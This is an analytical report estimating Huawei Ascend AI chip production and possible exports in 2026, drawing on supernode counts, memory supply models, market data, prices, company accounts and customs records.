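Public evidence rarely gives every term. More often, the number of machines is known but the mix is not, so the chip count can only be given as a range. If the same buyer had announced only "ten Ascend systems", the low end would be 80 chips, assuming all ten were eight-chip servers, and the high end would be 640, assuming all ten were 64-chip cabinets. Counting each system as one chip would understate even the low end by a factor of eight. If the systems were full CloudMatrix machines, it would understate the total by a factor of 384.

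A little more information would narrow the range considerably. If the buyer mentioned having at least one machine of each kind, the low value would rise to 136 and the high value would fall to 584. A photograph of the machine room might settle the exact count. The high value should come from the largest configuration the buyer could plausibly have received, not the largest one in a brochure. Otherwise, a single Atlas 950, with its theoretical 8,192 chips, would far outweigh every other entry in the tally.

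### The thousand systems of September 2026

Mint reports that Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 AI computing systems to customers. This figure is a good test of the formula because the original statement is more precise than Mint's account. David Wang (Wang Tao in Chinese), another of Huawei's rotating chairmen, made the statement in a speech in Shanghai on 17 September.

Wang announced that Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 Ascend supernodes ("目前已部署1000多套") and that they had more than 370 customers, according to 王 (2026), in *华为昇腾超节点已部署1000多套 下一代昇腾960提前亮相*. Huawei's English summary of the speech, *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026), gives the total as over 1,000 Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoDs and separately describes the Atlas 950 as being in large-scale commercial use. A Chinese account of the speech, *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026), also gives a total of more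 than 1,000 supernodes of the 910C type.

The systems are 910C machines with up to 384 chips each. "Shipped to customers" suggests that they all went to customers outside Huawei, but "deployed" could include machines that Huawei installed for its own cloud service.

If all 1,000 machines were full size, they would contain 384,000 chips. The total could be slightly higher, because "more than 1,000" might mean 1,050, which would add about 19,000 chips. But some machines may be smaller, since Huawei's technical documentation mentions SuperPoDs of "multiple specifications" and Xu said "up to 384" in 2025. If each machine had only one compute cabinet, 1,000 of them would contain 32,000 chips, though machines that small don't fit well with Mint's "hundreds of chips". An average of 200 chips per machine would give 200,000.

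An earlier disclosure raises the low value. Huawei said in July that more than 750 "Ascend 384" supernodes were in commercial use, 聯合新聞網 reports. If those 750 were full-size machines and the 250 added since then had only one cabinet each, the total is (750 × 384) + (250 × 32) = 296,000 chips, which makes the range roughly 300,000 to 400,000. This assumes that "384" describes every machine, but it may just be the product's name.

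The customer numbers give reason to doubt that all of these machines are full size. In September 2025 Huawei had deployed a little over 300 of them for a little over 20 customers, or about 15 each. A year later the average was under three. If every machine added in that year had gone to a new customer, the 350 or so new customers would have had two each on average, or 768 chips at full size. That is a modest purchase for an internet company but a large one for a university or a hospital group, and some of these customers may well have taken a smaller version. The pace is also odd. Huawei added about 450 machines in the ten months to July, then about 250 in the next two months. Deliveries may have accelerated, or Huawei may have started counting smaller 910C systems that it had left out of the "384" total. Full-size machines probably still account for most of the chips, but 384,000 is better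 treated as a high estimate than as a best estimate.

Assuming the wrong machine would distort the count far more than any of this. If each system had 1,024 chips, like the Atlas 950 on display in July, the same 1,000 systems would hold about a million chips. If each had 8,192, as in the 2025 announcement, they would hold 8.2 million, more than five times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

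Some of Huawei's totals cannot be used in the formula. Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* reports that the company had used its service for building AI data centres in more than 130 projects worldwide. This figure cannot be used to estimate chip exports, because a project has no standard number of accelerators, and Huawei can sell the service without any of its chips.

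### Which machines fit the Egyptian numbers

For the bid in Egypt, the number of chips is known but the type of machine is not. Lianhe Zaobao reports 1,408 chips for the training cloud and 600 for the two inference clusters. If Huawei sells accelerators in fixed groups, dividing these numbers by the size of each group might show which machine it had in mind.

| Accelerators per unit | Unit | 1,408 chips | 600 chips | 2,008 chips together |
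|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Server | 176 | 75 | 251 |
| 32 | Atlas 900 A3 cabinet | 44 | 18.75 | 62.75 |
| 64 | Atlas 950 cabinet | 22 | 9.38 | 31.38 |
| 88 | Atlas 960 cabinet, 2025 design | 16 | 6.82 | 22.82 |
| 384 | CloudMatrix 384 | 3.67 | 1.56 | 5.23 |
| 1,024 | Atlas 950 SuperPoD, 2026 size | 1.38 | 0.59 | 1.96 |

The training cloud would fill exactly 22 compute cabinets of the Atlas 950, which uses the right generation of chip and is well suited to training. The 600 inference chips don't fill a whole number of these cabinets, but they would fill 75 eight-chip servers, which are a normal way to buy inference capacity. These whole numbers suggest, but don't establish, that the chips would be installed in 22 cabinets for training and 75 servers for inference.

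It may be right, but the fact that 1,408 divides evenly by 64 is weak evidence for it. One in eight multiples of eight is also a multiple of 64, so an offer of only eight-chip servers would fairly often divide evenly by 64 by chance. The table already includes one such coincidence, since the 1,408 chips would also fill 16 cabinets of the Atlas 960 in its 2025 design, at 88 chips each. Huawei was offering a different chip, and the 960 will not be ready until 2027.

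The 1,408 chips in the offer could make up a training cloud of one full Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 1,024 chips, and a smaller one, with 384 chips in six cabinets. The smaller machine would match the CloudMatrix 384 in chip count only by coincidence, since CloudMatrix machines use 910Cs, which are not in the bid. The same 1,408 chips could also make up two equal machines of 11 cabinets each.

The inference chips are even harder to assign. Two equal clusters would have 300 chips each, enough for exactly 75 groups of four Atlas 350 cards but not for a whole number of eight-chip servers. The clusters need not be equal, though, and clusters of 304 and 296 chips would fit eight-chip servers exactly. Spare chips would change all of these calculations. If Huawei had included eight spares in the 1,408 chips, the working machines would contain 1,400, which is not a multiple of 64.

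The test also requires exact numbers for each part of an order. Eight-chip servers are the only unit in the table that fits the combined total of 2,008, so anyone who knew only that total would wrongly rule out an order that included 22 cabinets. The test doesn't work for Malaysia's "some 3,000" chips, because rounding could have removed or created any pattern. A parts list from the Egyptian tender would show which type of machine was ordered. Until one appears, the entry should give 1,408 and 600 chips and leave the type of machine blank.

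## The ceiling set by production and domestic demand

Huawei will probably make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, and Chinese customers want more than that. Subtracting their purchases from Huawei's output would not give a reliable estimate of exports, because the errors in both figures are many times larger than any reported export.

### From wafers to finished chips

Estimates of output usually start with wafers, the discs of silicon on which a factory prints many dies. The number of good dies depends on how many wafers the factory processes, how many dies fit on each, and the yield, which is the share of dies that work. Fewer large dies fit on a wafer, and each is more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, if 70 per cent of the 137-square-millimetre dies for a Huawei phone chip work, the same density of defects would leave only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre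 dies working.

By the same arithmetic, about 35 per cent of the Ascend 950's dies, which are roughly 400 square millimetres each, would work, compared with about 18 per cent of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies. Each chip uses two dies. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 140 of the 950's dies, of which about 50 would work, enough for 25 chips. The same wafer has room for only about 80 of the 910C's dies, of which about 14 would work, enough for seven chips.

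These yields are illustrative, but they show why Huawei probably chose smaller dies for the 950. They also suggest that logic dies don't limit production. At 25 chips per wafer, 750,000 chips would take 30,000 wafers a year, or 2,500 a month. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Even at half the assumed yield, the Ascend would need less than a tenth of that capacity.

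A finished chip also needs memory. Each 910C has 128 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in eight stacks of 16 gigabytes. The last step, packaging, joins the dies and the stacks into one unit, and some units fail. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent survive. For the 910C, the whole calculation is:

Finished chips = y × min(L ÷ 2, M ÷ 8)

L is the number of good logic dies, M is the number of memory stacks, y is the packaging yield, and "min" means the smaller of the two values. With 2 million dies and 4 million stacks, Huawei would have enough logic for a million chips but enough memory for only 500,000. It would finish 400,000 after packaging losses, and another million dies would not raise that number because memory is the limit.

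High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has been the scarce input since at least 2025. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC would make enough dies that year for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but that Huawei would finish only 805,000 chips of all kinds. The main HBM makers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Washington announced controls on HBM sales to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of that month. In the weeks between, Samsung alone sent China 7 million stacks. Patel and colleagues estimate that China procured 13 million foreign stacks in all, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs before packaging losses and 1.3 million after.

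### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI builds its estimate from the memory supply, because each Ascend model depends on a different source.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese-made | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM left over from the stockpile | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 |

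The figure for the 950PR is a company target. In March the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2026) carried a report in which two insiders said Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 of these chips during the year, with mass production starting in April and full shipments in the second half. Epoch AI judges that Chinese factories could supply the memory, but it did not derive the 750,000 figure from wafers or yields. Half of the 1.5 million therefore depends on Huawei meeting its plan. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expects to ship, but the match offers limited support because both figures depend on Huawei's expectations.

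Sources also disagree about what memory the 950PR uses. Epoch AI thinks it is not true HBM, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the logic dies. But according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, Huawei's Atlas 350 card, which uses the 950PR, has 112 gigabytes of HBM. The disagreement may only be about names, since Huawei calls its own memory designs HBM. If the 950PR does need scarce HBM stacks, though, it competes with the 950DT for them, and 750,000 looks much harder to reach.

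Epoch AI calculates the 910C figure from Huawei's inventory of memory stacks. It assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of the 13 million foreign stacks, or 10.4 million. In late 2024 and 2025 Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight. Those chips contain about 6.1 million stacks, but making them used 7.6 million because a fifth of packages failed. The remaining 2.8 million would go into 350,000 more 910Cs, of which 280,000 would survive packaging. Epoch AI then adds 150,000 chips because it estimates that smuggled memory covered part of the 2025 production, leaving more of the stockpile for 2026.

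Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. It starts from the monthly revenue of two distributors that analysts suspect of smuggling HBM into China. Epoch AI treats revenue above the usual level as payment for smuggled memory and divides it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. If buyers paid $30, the same revenue would represent half as much memory. The higher price is plausible because *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relays a Reuters report that HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price.

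CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, is supposed to supply most of the memory for the 950DT. DRAM is ordinary working memory, which manufacturers stack to make HBM. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT was devoting 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and will devote 30,000 by the end of 2026. It assumes that CXMT reaches these rates only in December, and that five months pass between starting a memory wafer and finishing an Ascend chip. Memory that CXMT starts in August 2026 therefore counts towards 2027. Together, these two timing assumptions cut the estimate for chips with Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

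Even so, 240,000 now looks optimistic. Popa reports that in late October only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's most advanced HBM was usable, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix, and that CXMT would begin limited production within two months. With the five-month lag that Epoch AI uses, that memory would reach finished chips in the spring of 2027. A month later, Tom's Hardware wrote that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume, and that nobody had confirmed any production at XMC, the smaller company that Epoch AI includes as a second supplier. The cluster in Shantou runs on 950DTs, so some have been made. Huawei doesn't say who makes their memory. It may be an older CXMT product, of which Huawei has received samples, or it may be smuggled.

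The total varies widely with these assumptions. It falls to 1.26 million without any Chinese HBM, and to 1.27 million without any smuggled memory, including the smuggled memory that extended the stockpile. Without either source, it is 1.03 million. If the timing adjustments were wrong and Chinese HBM reached Huawei as fast as the headline wafer figures imply, the total would be about 2.2 million.

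Epoch AI puts 2025 production at 800,000, so output would nearly double in 2026. Without the 950PR, it would fall to 750,000. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues had forecast that Huawei would make fewer than a million chips in 2026 unless it found more foreign HBM, and they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for serving large models at scale. They seem to have been right about HBM, but Huawei designed a chip that is useful without it.

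The stock of foreign logic dies is running out too. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million of them from TSMC in breach of American export controls, enough for 1.45 million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to use them up by mid-2026. SMIC can replace these dies more easily than CXMT can replace the memory.

### What the other counts include

IDC counts accelerators shipped in China from both Chinese and foreign companies, so its total for the first half of 2026 includes 678,000 from Nvidia as well as 572,000 from Huawei, according to The Standard. In 2025, IDC counted roughly 4 million accelerators, of which 1.65 million came from Chinese makers, including about 812,000 from Huawei, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026).

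IDC's definition appears broad. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Nvidia's chief executive said in the spring of 2026 that the company's share in China had dropped to zero, yet IDC found that Nvidia was still the largest supplier. IDC did not say which Nvidia products it counted, or whether they included smuggled chips. Nvidia's chief executive may have meant only the data-centre chips that the company sells openly to China.

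The market-research firm DIGITIMES counts only "high-end cloud AI accelerators", a narrower category than IDC's. Its April forecast, *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026), puts shipments by all Chinese vendors at 2.123 million in 2026, up 136 per cent. That growth rate implies about 900,000 in 2025, little more than half of IDC's 1.65 million for the same companies. If DIGITIMES counted every Huawei chip in IDC's total, fewer than 90,000 would be left for all the other Chinese makers, but IDC attributes about 265,000 to Alibaba's T-Head alone. DIGITIMES must therefore leave out many of the less powerful chips that IDC includes.

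| Source | Period | Units | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | Ascend chips produced |
| Epoch AI | 2026, estimate | 1.5 million | Ascend chips produced |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025, estimate | 805,000 | Ascend chips produced |
| Khaleej Times (IDC) | 2025 | 812,000 | Huawei accelerators shipped in China |
| The Standard (IDC) | January to June 2026 | 572,000 | Huawei accelerators shipped in China |
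| The Standard (IDC) | January to June 2026 | 2.008 million | All accelerators shipped in China |
| DIGITIMES | 2026, forecast | 2.123 million | High-end cloud accelerators from Chinese vendors |

The three figures for Huawei in 2025 lie within 12,000 of each other, but the two production estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's wafer estimates for CXMT and the same figure of 13 million stockpiled stacks. IDC's figure is a better check because it measures shipments rather than factory inputs. It supports a total of around 800,000 but isn't precise enough to distinguish 780,000 from 830,000.

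DIGITIMES expects Huawei to take more than half of the market in 2026. If that market is the 2.123 million high-end chips, Huawei would ship at least 1.06 million. This is compatible with Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million, but also with the much lower totals that follow if Chinese HBM arrives late.

### Why subtraction does not reveal the exports

Economists often estimate a quantity they can't observe by subtracting everything they can. For chips, this residual method would be:

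Exports = production − domestic sales − additions to stock

If Huawei made 1,000 chips, sold 900 in China and put 60 in a warehouse, it must have exported the other 40. The change in stock can also be negative. Epoch AI's production mix for 2026 contains no 910Bs, so if Huawei sent 600 of them to Egypt, they would probably come from chips it made earlier. Its exports would rise by 600 and its stock would fall by the same number.

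Subtracting IDC's 812,000 domestic shipments in 2025 from Epoch AI's 800,000 chips produced gives exports of minus 12,000, before accounting for any change in stock. An error of 1.5 per cent in either figure would explain the negative result, as would a few days' worth of chips that Huawei finished in December 2024 and shipped in January.

The same method doesn't give a meaningful estimate of exports for 2026 either. IDC expects total shipments in China to grow by 19 per cent, to about 4.8 million. If Huawei keeps the 28.5 per cent share it had in the first half, it will ship about 1.36 million chips at home. Subtracting these from 1.5 million leaves 140,000, about 70 times the number in the Egyptian bid. But this remainder would disappear if Huawei's share for the year were 31.5 per cent, which is quite possible now that the 950PR is shipping in volume.

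The production estimate alone is too uncertain for the method to work. A 10 per cent error in an estimate of 1.5 million chips is 150,000 chips, about 75 times the 2,008 that Huawei offered Egypt. To detect a sale as small as that offer, an estimator would need to know production to within about 0.1 per cent, and domestic sales and stocks just as precisely. Even 10 per cent is optimistic, because Epoch AI's total can change by 16 per cent depending on what happens to one memory supplier.

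Timing adds another error, because production, shipment, sale and installation can fall in different months. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC's logic wafers take about eight months to become packaged Ascend chips. A wafer started in April 2026 could therefore become a chip that Huawei finishes in December, ships in January and switches on at a customer's site in March. Some sources would count that chip in 2026 and others in 2027. Huawei shipped nearly 3,200 accelerators a day in China in the first half of 2026, so moving the end of the accounting period by one day would change the result by more than the whole Egyptian bid.

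Some chips would also be counted in the wrong term of the equation. If a Chinese internet company buys 5,000 Ascend chips in Shenzhen and later moves them to its own data centre in Malaysia, IDC could correctly record a domestic shipment even though the chips have left the country. It is also unclear whether IDC counts the chips that Huawei installs in its own cloud division. And nobody outside Huawei knows how many finished chips it holds as spares or stores until the other parts of a machine are ready.

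### What the ceiling does establish

Production figures are more useful for testing large export claims. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 950DT output to be only 320,000 chips in 2026, and DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia alone needs at least 160,000. Even if the site takes several years to fill, a report that Huawei exported 100,000 950DTs in 2026 would need very strong evidence, because that would be nearly a third of the year's output. Exports of 1,408 would fit easily within that output.

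The ceiling for the 910C may soon drop. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpiled memory for this model in 2026. Malaysia was evaluating 910Cs in September, and if it delays its decision until the memory runs out, Huawei may have to supply them from its remaining finished chips or offer a newer model.

Huawei's factories could supply more chips than the company has reportedly offered abroad. Huawei makes about 4,100 Ascend chips a day by Epoch AI's estimate, so half a day's output would fill the Egyptian order. If it exports only a few thousand chips a year, the reason is demand at home, weak interest abroad or American pressure.

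Domestic demand is strong, and Xu has said that Huawei cannot meet it. Rising prices also suggest a shortage. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that in September Huawei was quoting more than RMB 250,000 (about US$37,000) for a 950DT card, 20 to 50 per cent more than two months earlier. Higher memory costs explain part of the increase, but customers with other options would have resisted it. Orders at Huawei's rivals also exceed supply. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has reportedly pre-ordered 200,000 chips from Cambricon, according to TrendForce, while IDC estimates that Cambricon shipped only about 116,000 in China in all of 2025.

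While this shortage lasts, each exported chip is one that a Chinese developer has to wait for or do without. But if Egypt paid the same price as DeepSeek, Huawei's revenue would be unchanged, and only DeepSeek would be worse off. Huawei would earn less only if it gave foreign buyers a discount, which it might well have to do to compensate them for the American legal risk.

A company with state backing may still choose to export some chips despite the shortage at home. A foreign government that builds its public services on Ascend chips has a reason to buy more of them later, and its programmers learn Huawei's software. A few thousand chips may be enough to achieve this, and exporting them would hardly affect China's own AI industry. The 1,408 training chips in the Egyptian bid are less than 1 per cent of what DeepSeek wants for one site. The shortage is therefore good evidence against exports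 of several hundred thousand chips in 2026, but weak evidence against exports of several thousand.

Exporting older chips, such as the 910Bs that Huawei offered abroad in 2025, deprives Chinese developers of less. Chips that those developers no longer want could go abroad even in a severe shortage, and a ceiling based on this year's production would not count them.

### What would loosen the limit

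The limit depends mainly on how much HBM China can make in 2027 and 2028. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT will devote 55,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share to fall from 75 to 65 per cent over the same period, as Cambricon, Alibaba and others compete for the memory. Huawei's monthly supply would still nearly triple, from 22,500 wafers at the end of 2026 to 65,000 at the end of 2028.

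CXMT probably has room for this. Morgan Stanley estimates that its total capacity could reach 500,000 wafers a month by 2028, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). HBM would take a fifth of that capacity. CXMT is also building a plant in Shanghai to stack and package HBM, due by the end of 2026 according to Tom's Hardware. It is building a DRAM factory there too, which should reach volume production in 2027.

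Yield may matter as much as new factories. If CXMT raised the usable share of its HBM from 25 to 50 per cent, it would double its usable output from the same number of wafers. With the extra wafers as well, Huawei would have almost six times as much usable memory at the end of 2028 as at the end of 2026. The number of chips would grow more slowly because later models each need more memory. Even moving from the 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT to the 144-gigabyte one would cut the number of chips that a given memory supply allows by a third.

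These forecasts could be badly wrong in either direction. In *中 CXMT "선수금 16배 늘었다"…삼성·SK 추격할 양산 경쟁력은 미지수*, 조 quotes a South Korean industry source who says even Korean chipmakers don't clearly know how much their Chinese competitors produce. Another source in the article thinks Chinese announcements tend to exaggerate what the factories can deliver. Logic dies or packaging could also become the scarcest input once memory is plentiful, which would make Epoch AI's figures for 2027 and 2028 upper limits.

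A change in American policy could raise Chinese AI chip production faster than a new factory would. Patel and colleagues report that in the 2025 trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but not to expand access to TSMC or chipmaking machines. If Washington agreed, Huawei could pair foreign memory with logic dies from SMIC within months. More smuggling would have a similar but smaller effect, as would another chip that, like the 950PR, can use slower memory.

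None of this would lead directly to more exports, because Chinese customers would get the extra chips first. If Huawei made 3 million chips in 2028 and Chinese companies wanted 4 million, it would face the same choice as in 2026. Lower prices or shorter delivery times in China would be an earlier sign that exports were about to grow, since Huawei would then have chips it could not sell at home on the same terms.

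## Estimating from prices, company accounts, trade records and power

Exports of a few thousand chips don't show up in production figures, but they can be estimated from budgets, company accounts, customs records or electricity connections. Dividing the money spent on accelerators by the price of one, or the power they use by the power each one draws, gives the number of chips. The hard part is estimating how much of the total money or power goes to the accelerators.

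### Contract value

When a government announces a budget but no quantity, the estimate is:

Chips = budget × share spent on accelerators ÷ price per chip

A ministry that has US$10 million, spends 40 per cent of it on accelerators and pays $16,000 for each would get 250 chips.

Prices are the better-documented input. According to Mint's *Chinas AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, a Reuters story from September 2026, the 910C rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000 (about US$16,400). The 950PR rose from roughly 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000 (about $12,000). The 950DT cost more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,300).

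Bloomberg reported that the price of the 950DT rose about 60 per cent in three months, according to *Huawei-Aktie* on the German site finanzen.net. This and Reuters' figure of 20 to 50 per cent can both be right, because Reuters looked at two months and terms vary between contracts. A 60 per cent rise implies an earlier price of about 156,000 yuan, or $23,300, not far above the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed.

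These are quotes to customers in China. Huawei sells the chips in lots of eight or more, and the price depends on order size and extras such as networking. A foreign buyer might get a discount for taking on the American legal risk, or might pay more because a distributor adds a margin.

A Chinese purchase gives a rough check on the price of the older 910B. 陳 reports in *歷史性轉折！中國三大電信商棄輝達AI晶片 中國移動首次大規模採購華為昇藤910B* that China Mobile agreed to pay $22 million for about 1,800 of these chips and 200 Atlas 800 servers. If the chips are the ones inside the servers, each cost about $12,200, including its share of the server. If the servers came with eight more chips each, the total is 3,400 chips at about $6,500 each. Neither reading fits quite well, since 1,800 chips in 200 servers would be nine per server.

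The share spent on accelerators is much less certain. 聯合新聞網 reports that Huawei had delivered 550 CloudMatrix 384 systems by early 2026, at an average price of 150 million yuan each. At the 910C's price at the time, the 384 accelerators in each system would have cost about 35 million yuan, or 23 per cent of the total. The rest would have paid for ordinary processors, an unusually large network, cabinets and cooling. That seems a lot for those parts, and the price may well include installation and support, but 23 per cent is a useful low estimate of the accelerators' share.

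A national programme also has to pay for buildings, staff and software. If these take half the money, the accelerators' share of the whole budget falls to about 12 per cent. A buyer who already has an empty data centre and orders plain eight-chip servers might spend 60 per cent on accelerators. The table below applies these two shares, and a guessed middle value of 30 per cent, to the RM2 billion (US$494 million) that Malaysia has budgeted for its sovereign AI cloud.

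| Model and price | 12% on accelerators | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR at $12,000 | 4,900 | 12,400 | 24,700 |
| 910C at $16,400 | 3,600 | 9,000 | 18,100 |
| 950DT before the rise, at $23,300 | 2,500 | 6,400 | 12,700 |
| 950DT after the rise, at $37,300 | 1,600 | 4,000 | 7,900 |

The largest result is about 15 times the smallest. Malaysia was evaluating the 910C, which narrows the range to between 3,600 and 18,100 chips, and the share accounts for all of the remaining spread. The 60 per cent price rise has a smaller effect, cutting the number of 950DTs that a fixed budget buys by three-eighths. Using the early-summer price in September would have given an estimate of 6,400 chips when the money would buy only 4,000.

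The method fails completely when the contract isn't for accelerators. 聯合新聞網 also describes a 150 million yuan contract for a computing platform in Shenzhen. The money is for data storage, a security system and software that manages computing resources, and the most prominent item is a Huawei storage machine for backups. Dividing the contract's value by the price of a 910C would wrongly give about 1,360 chips.

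For Egypt, the number of chips is known but the price is not, so the formula can be used in reverse to estimate the price. At current Chinese prices, the 1,408 training chips would cost about $53 million if they are 950DTs and $17 million if they are 950PRs. A leaked price list from the tender would therefore be good evidence of which model Huawei offered, which some accounts of the bid specify more precisely than others.

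The 950DT cluster in Shantou also has a published cost, a billion yuan, but no published chip count. If 30 per cent of that went on accelerators, the cluster would hold about 1,200. That is close to the 1,024 in the Atlas 950 SuperPoD that Huawei displayed in July, and ServerNews mentions another 950DT cluster in Shanghai with room for up to 1,024. Shantou could plausibly have one machine of that size, with accelerators making up 26 per cent of the cost, but this is a guess.

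### Company accounts

For Nvidia, revenue is one of the best guides to the number of chips sold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes how the group combines earnings reports, company disclosures, analyst coverage and news reports to estimate sales of each chip model. Estimating exports from accounts would require revenue by place as well:

Chips = overseas revenue × share from accelerators ÷ average price

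Three of Huawei's smaller rivals are publicly listed. Cambricon and Moore Threads trade in Shanghai, where annual reports normally split revenue into domestic and overseas. Biren trades in Hong Kong, where accounting standards require companies to report domestic and foreign revenue separately. None of the reported foreign deals involves these three companies, so a central estimate can put their exports at zero until their accounts show foreign revenue.

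Company accounts could be used to detect much smaller foreign sales than production estimates can. If 1 per cent of Cambricon's 2025 revenue had come from accelerators sold abroad, at the same average price as the 116,000 or so it shipped at home, that would be about 1,200 chips, more than half the size of the Egyptian bid. An auditor would notice a 1 per cent error in revenue much sooner than an outside analyst would notice one in factory output. Audited accounts that show no overseas revenue are therefore quite strong evidence that a company sold nothing directly to foreign customers.

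It is weaker evidence that none of its chips left the country, because accounts generally classify revenue by the customer's location, while the export count depends on where the chips go. If a Chinese internet company buys Cambricon chips in Beijing and flies them to Johor, the revenue is domestic. If it buys them through its Singapore subsidiary and installs them in Beijing, Cambricon may report overseas revenue. Chinese accounts also commonly treat Hong Kong as overseas, so sales to a Hong Kong distributor would count as overseas revenue even if the distributor sent every chip back to Shenzhen.

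Overseas revenue can also include products other than AI accelerators. Moore Threads, for example, makes graphics cards for ordinary computers as well as accelerators. If it reported 50 million yuan of overseas revenue, the money could have come from 1,000 accelerators at an assumed 50,000 yuan each, or entirely from gaming cards.

Huawei's annual accounts break down revenue by region and by line of business, but not by both together, so they don't show, for example, how much computing hardware it sold in Africa. Its region for Europe, the Middle East and Africa has annual sales well above 100 billion yuan, most of them unrelated to AI chips. The whole Egyptian order would be worth about 400 to 500 million yuan at current prices. That would raise the region's sales by less than half a per cent, which is too little to distinguish from the effect of a slightly better year for phones or a small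 movement in the euro.

Cloud services make the regional figures even harder to interpret, because payments from foreign customers who rent Ascend 950 clusters could raise Huawei's overseas revenue without any chips leaving China. The regional accounts can rule out chip exports worth tens of billions of yuan, which nobody has alleged, but not exports worth a few hundred million.

A buyer's accounts may be more revealing. According to 최's *말레이시아, 美 경고에도 화웨이 AI 칩 채택 검토*, Malaysia reportedly chose Telekom Malaysia, the national telecommunications company, as the main operator of its sovereign AI project. Telekom Malaysia is listed and much smaller than Huawei, so an equipment order of several hundred million ringgit would be large enough to show up in its capital spending, although the accounts might not name the supplier.

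### Customs records

Almost every country classifies traded goods with the same six-digit Harmonized System codes. Ascend hardware could appear under at least five of these codes.

| Code | What it covers | Ascend hardware that would normally fall under it |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.49 | Computers presented as complete systems | A cabinet or supernode shipped as one system |
| 8471.50 | Processing units of computers | Servers |
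| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | Accelerator cards and modules |
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Packaged chips not yet on a board |
| 8517.62 | Equipment for transmitting data | Network cabinets and switches |

The same order can appear differently in trade records depending on how Huawei packs it. A supernode might cross the border as one complete system, or as 16 crates of servers and switches plus a separate box of cards. Customs officers don't always agree on whether an accelerator card is a part of a computer or a separate unit, so cards can also appear under a sixth code, 8471.80. Where the records give quantities, they count the type of item the code covers, so a server containing eight accelerators counts as one item.

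Analysts often compare what the exporter recorded with what the importer recorded, a technique known as mirror statistics. The two figures should differ by the cost of transport, because exporters usually value goods at the port of departure while importers usually add freight and insurance:

Unexplained gap = recorded imports − recorded exports × (1 + freight and insurance rate)

If China recorded $100 million of servers going to a country, the country recorded $112 million arriving, and transport added 4 per cent, the unexplained gap would be $8 million. This gap measures the ordinary disagreement between the two records, not hidden Ascend exports. A shipment would have to be about that large before anyone could notice it.

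Trade through Hong Kong is one reason for such gaps. If Huawei trucks servers from Shenzhen to Hong Kong and a forwarder flies them to Kuala Lumpur, China may record an export to Hong Kong, while Malaysia, which looks at where the goods were made, may record an import from China. Adding China's exports to Hong Kong and to Malaysia could count some shipments twice, but leaving out Hong Kong would miss others. Goods can also enter Hong Kong and return to the mainland.

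China and Egypt are a better pair for this test than China and Malaysia. Stan reports that AI chip shipments to Egypt have needed American permission since 2023, which should have kept the number of Nvidia servers there low. If the 1,408 training chips are 950DTs, they would be worth about $53 million, and the servers containing them would raise the customs value to perhaps $90 million or more. If Egypt's monthly imports of Chinese servers are normally small, these deliveries should stand out in both countries' trade records.

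An analyst would begin with several years of monthly figures under all the codes in the table, to learn the usual level and gap. Portable computers can be left out because they have their own code, 8471.30. If Egypt then signed with Huawei, the analyst would look for a rise in both countries' figures during the twelve-month build, in items expensive enough to be AI servers. No such rise was due by December 2026, because Egypt had not announced an award. The trade records can therefore be used to check a future delivery, but an increase in the 2026 figures would more likely have another cause.

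Even Egypt's trade records may soon become harder to interpret. If some of the servers for the country's planned Nvidia-based centre come from factories in China, they will enter under the same customs codes and in the same years as any Ascend machines.

A server's declared value doesn't show whether it contains Huawei or Nvidia chips. Bloomberg's source put the price of Huawei's 950DT at about that of Nvidia's B200, so servers with eight of either would have similar declared values. A server with eight of Huawei's 910Cs would be cheaper, but so would an Nvidia server with older or fewer chips.

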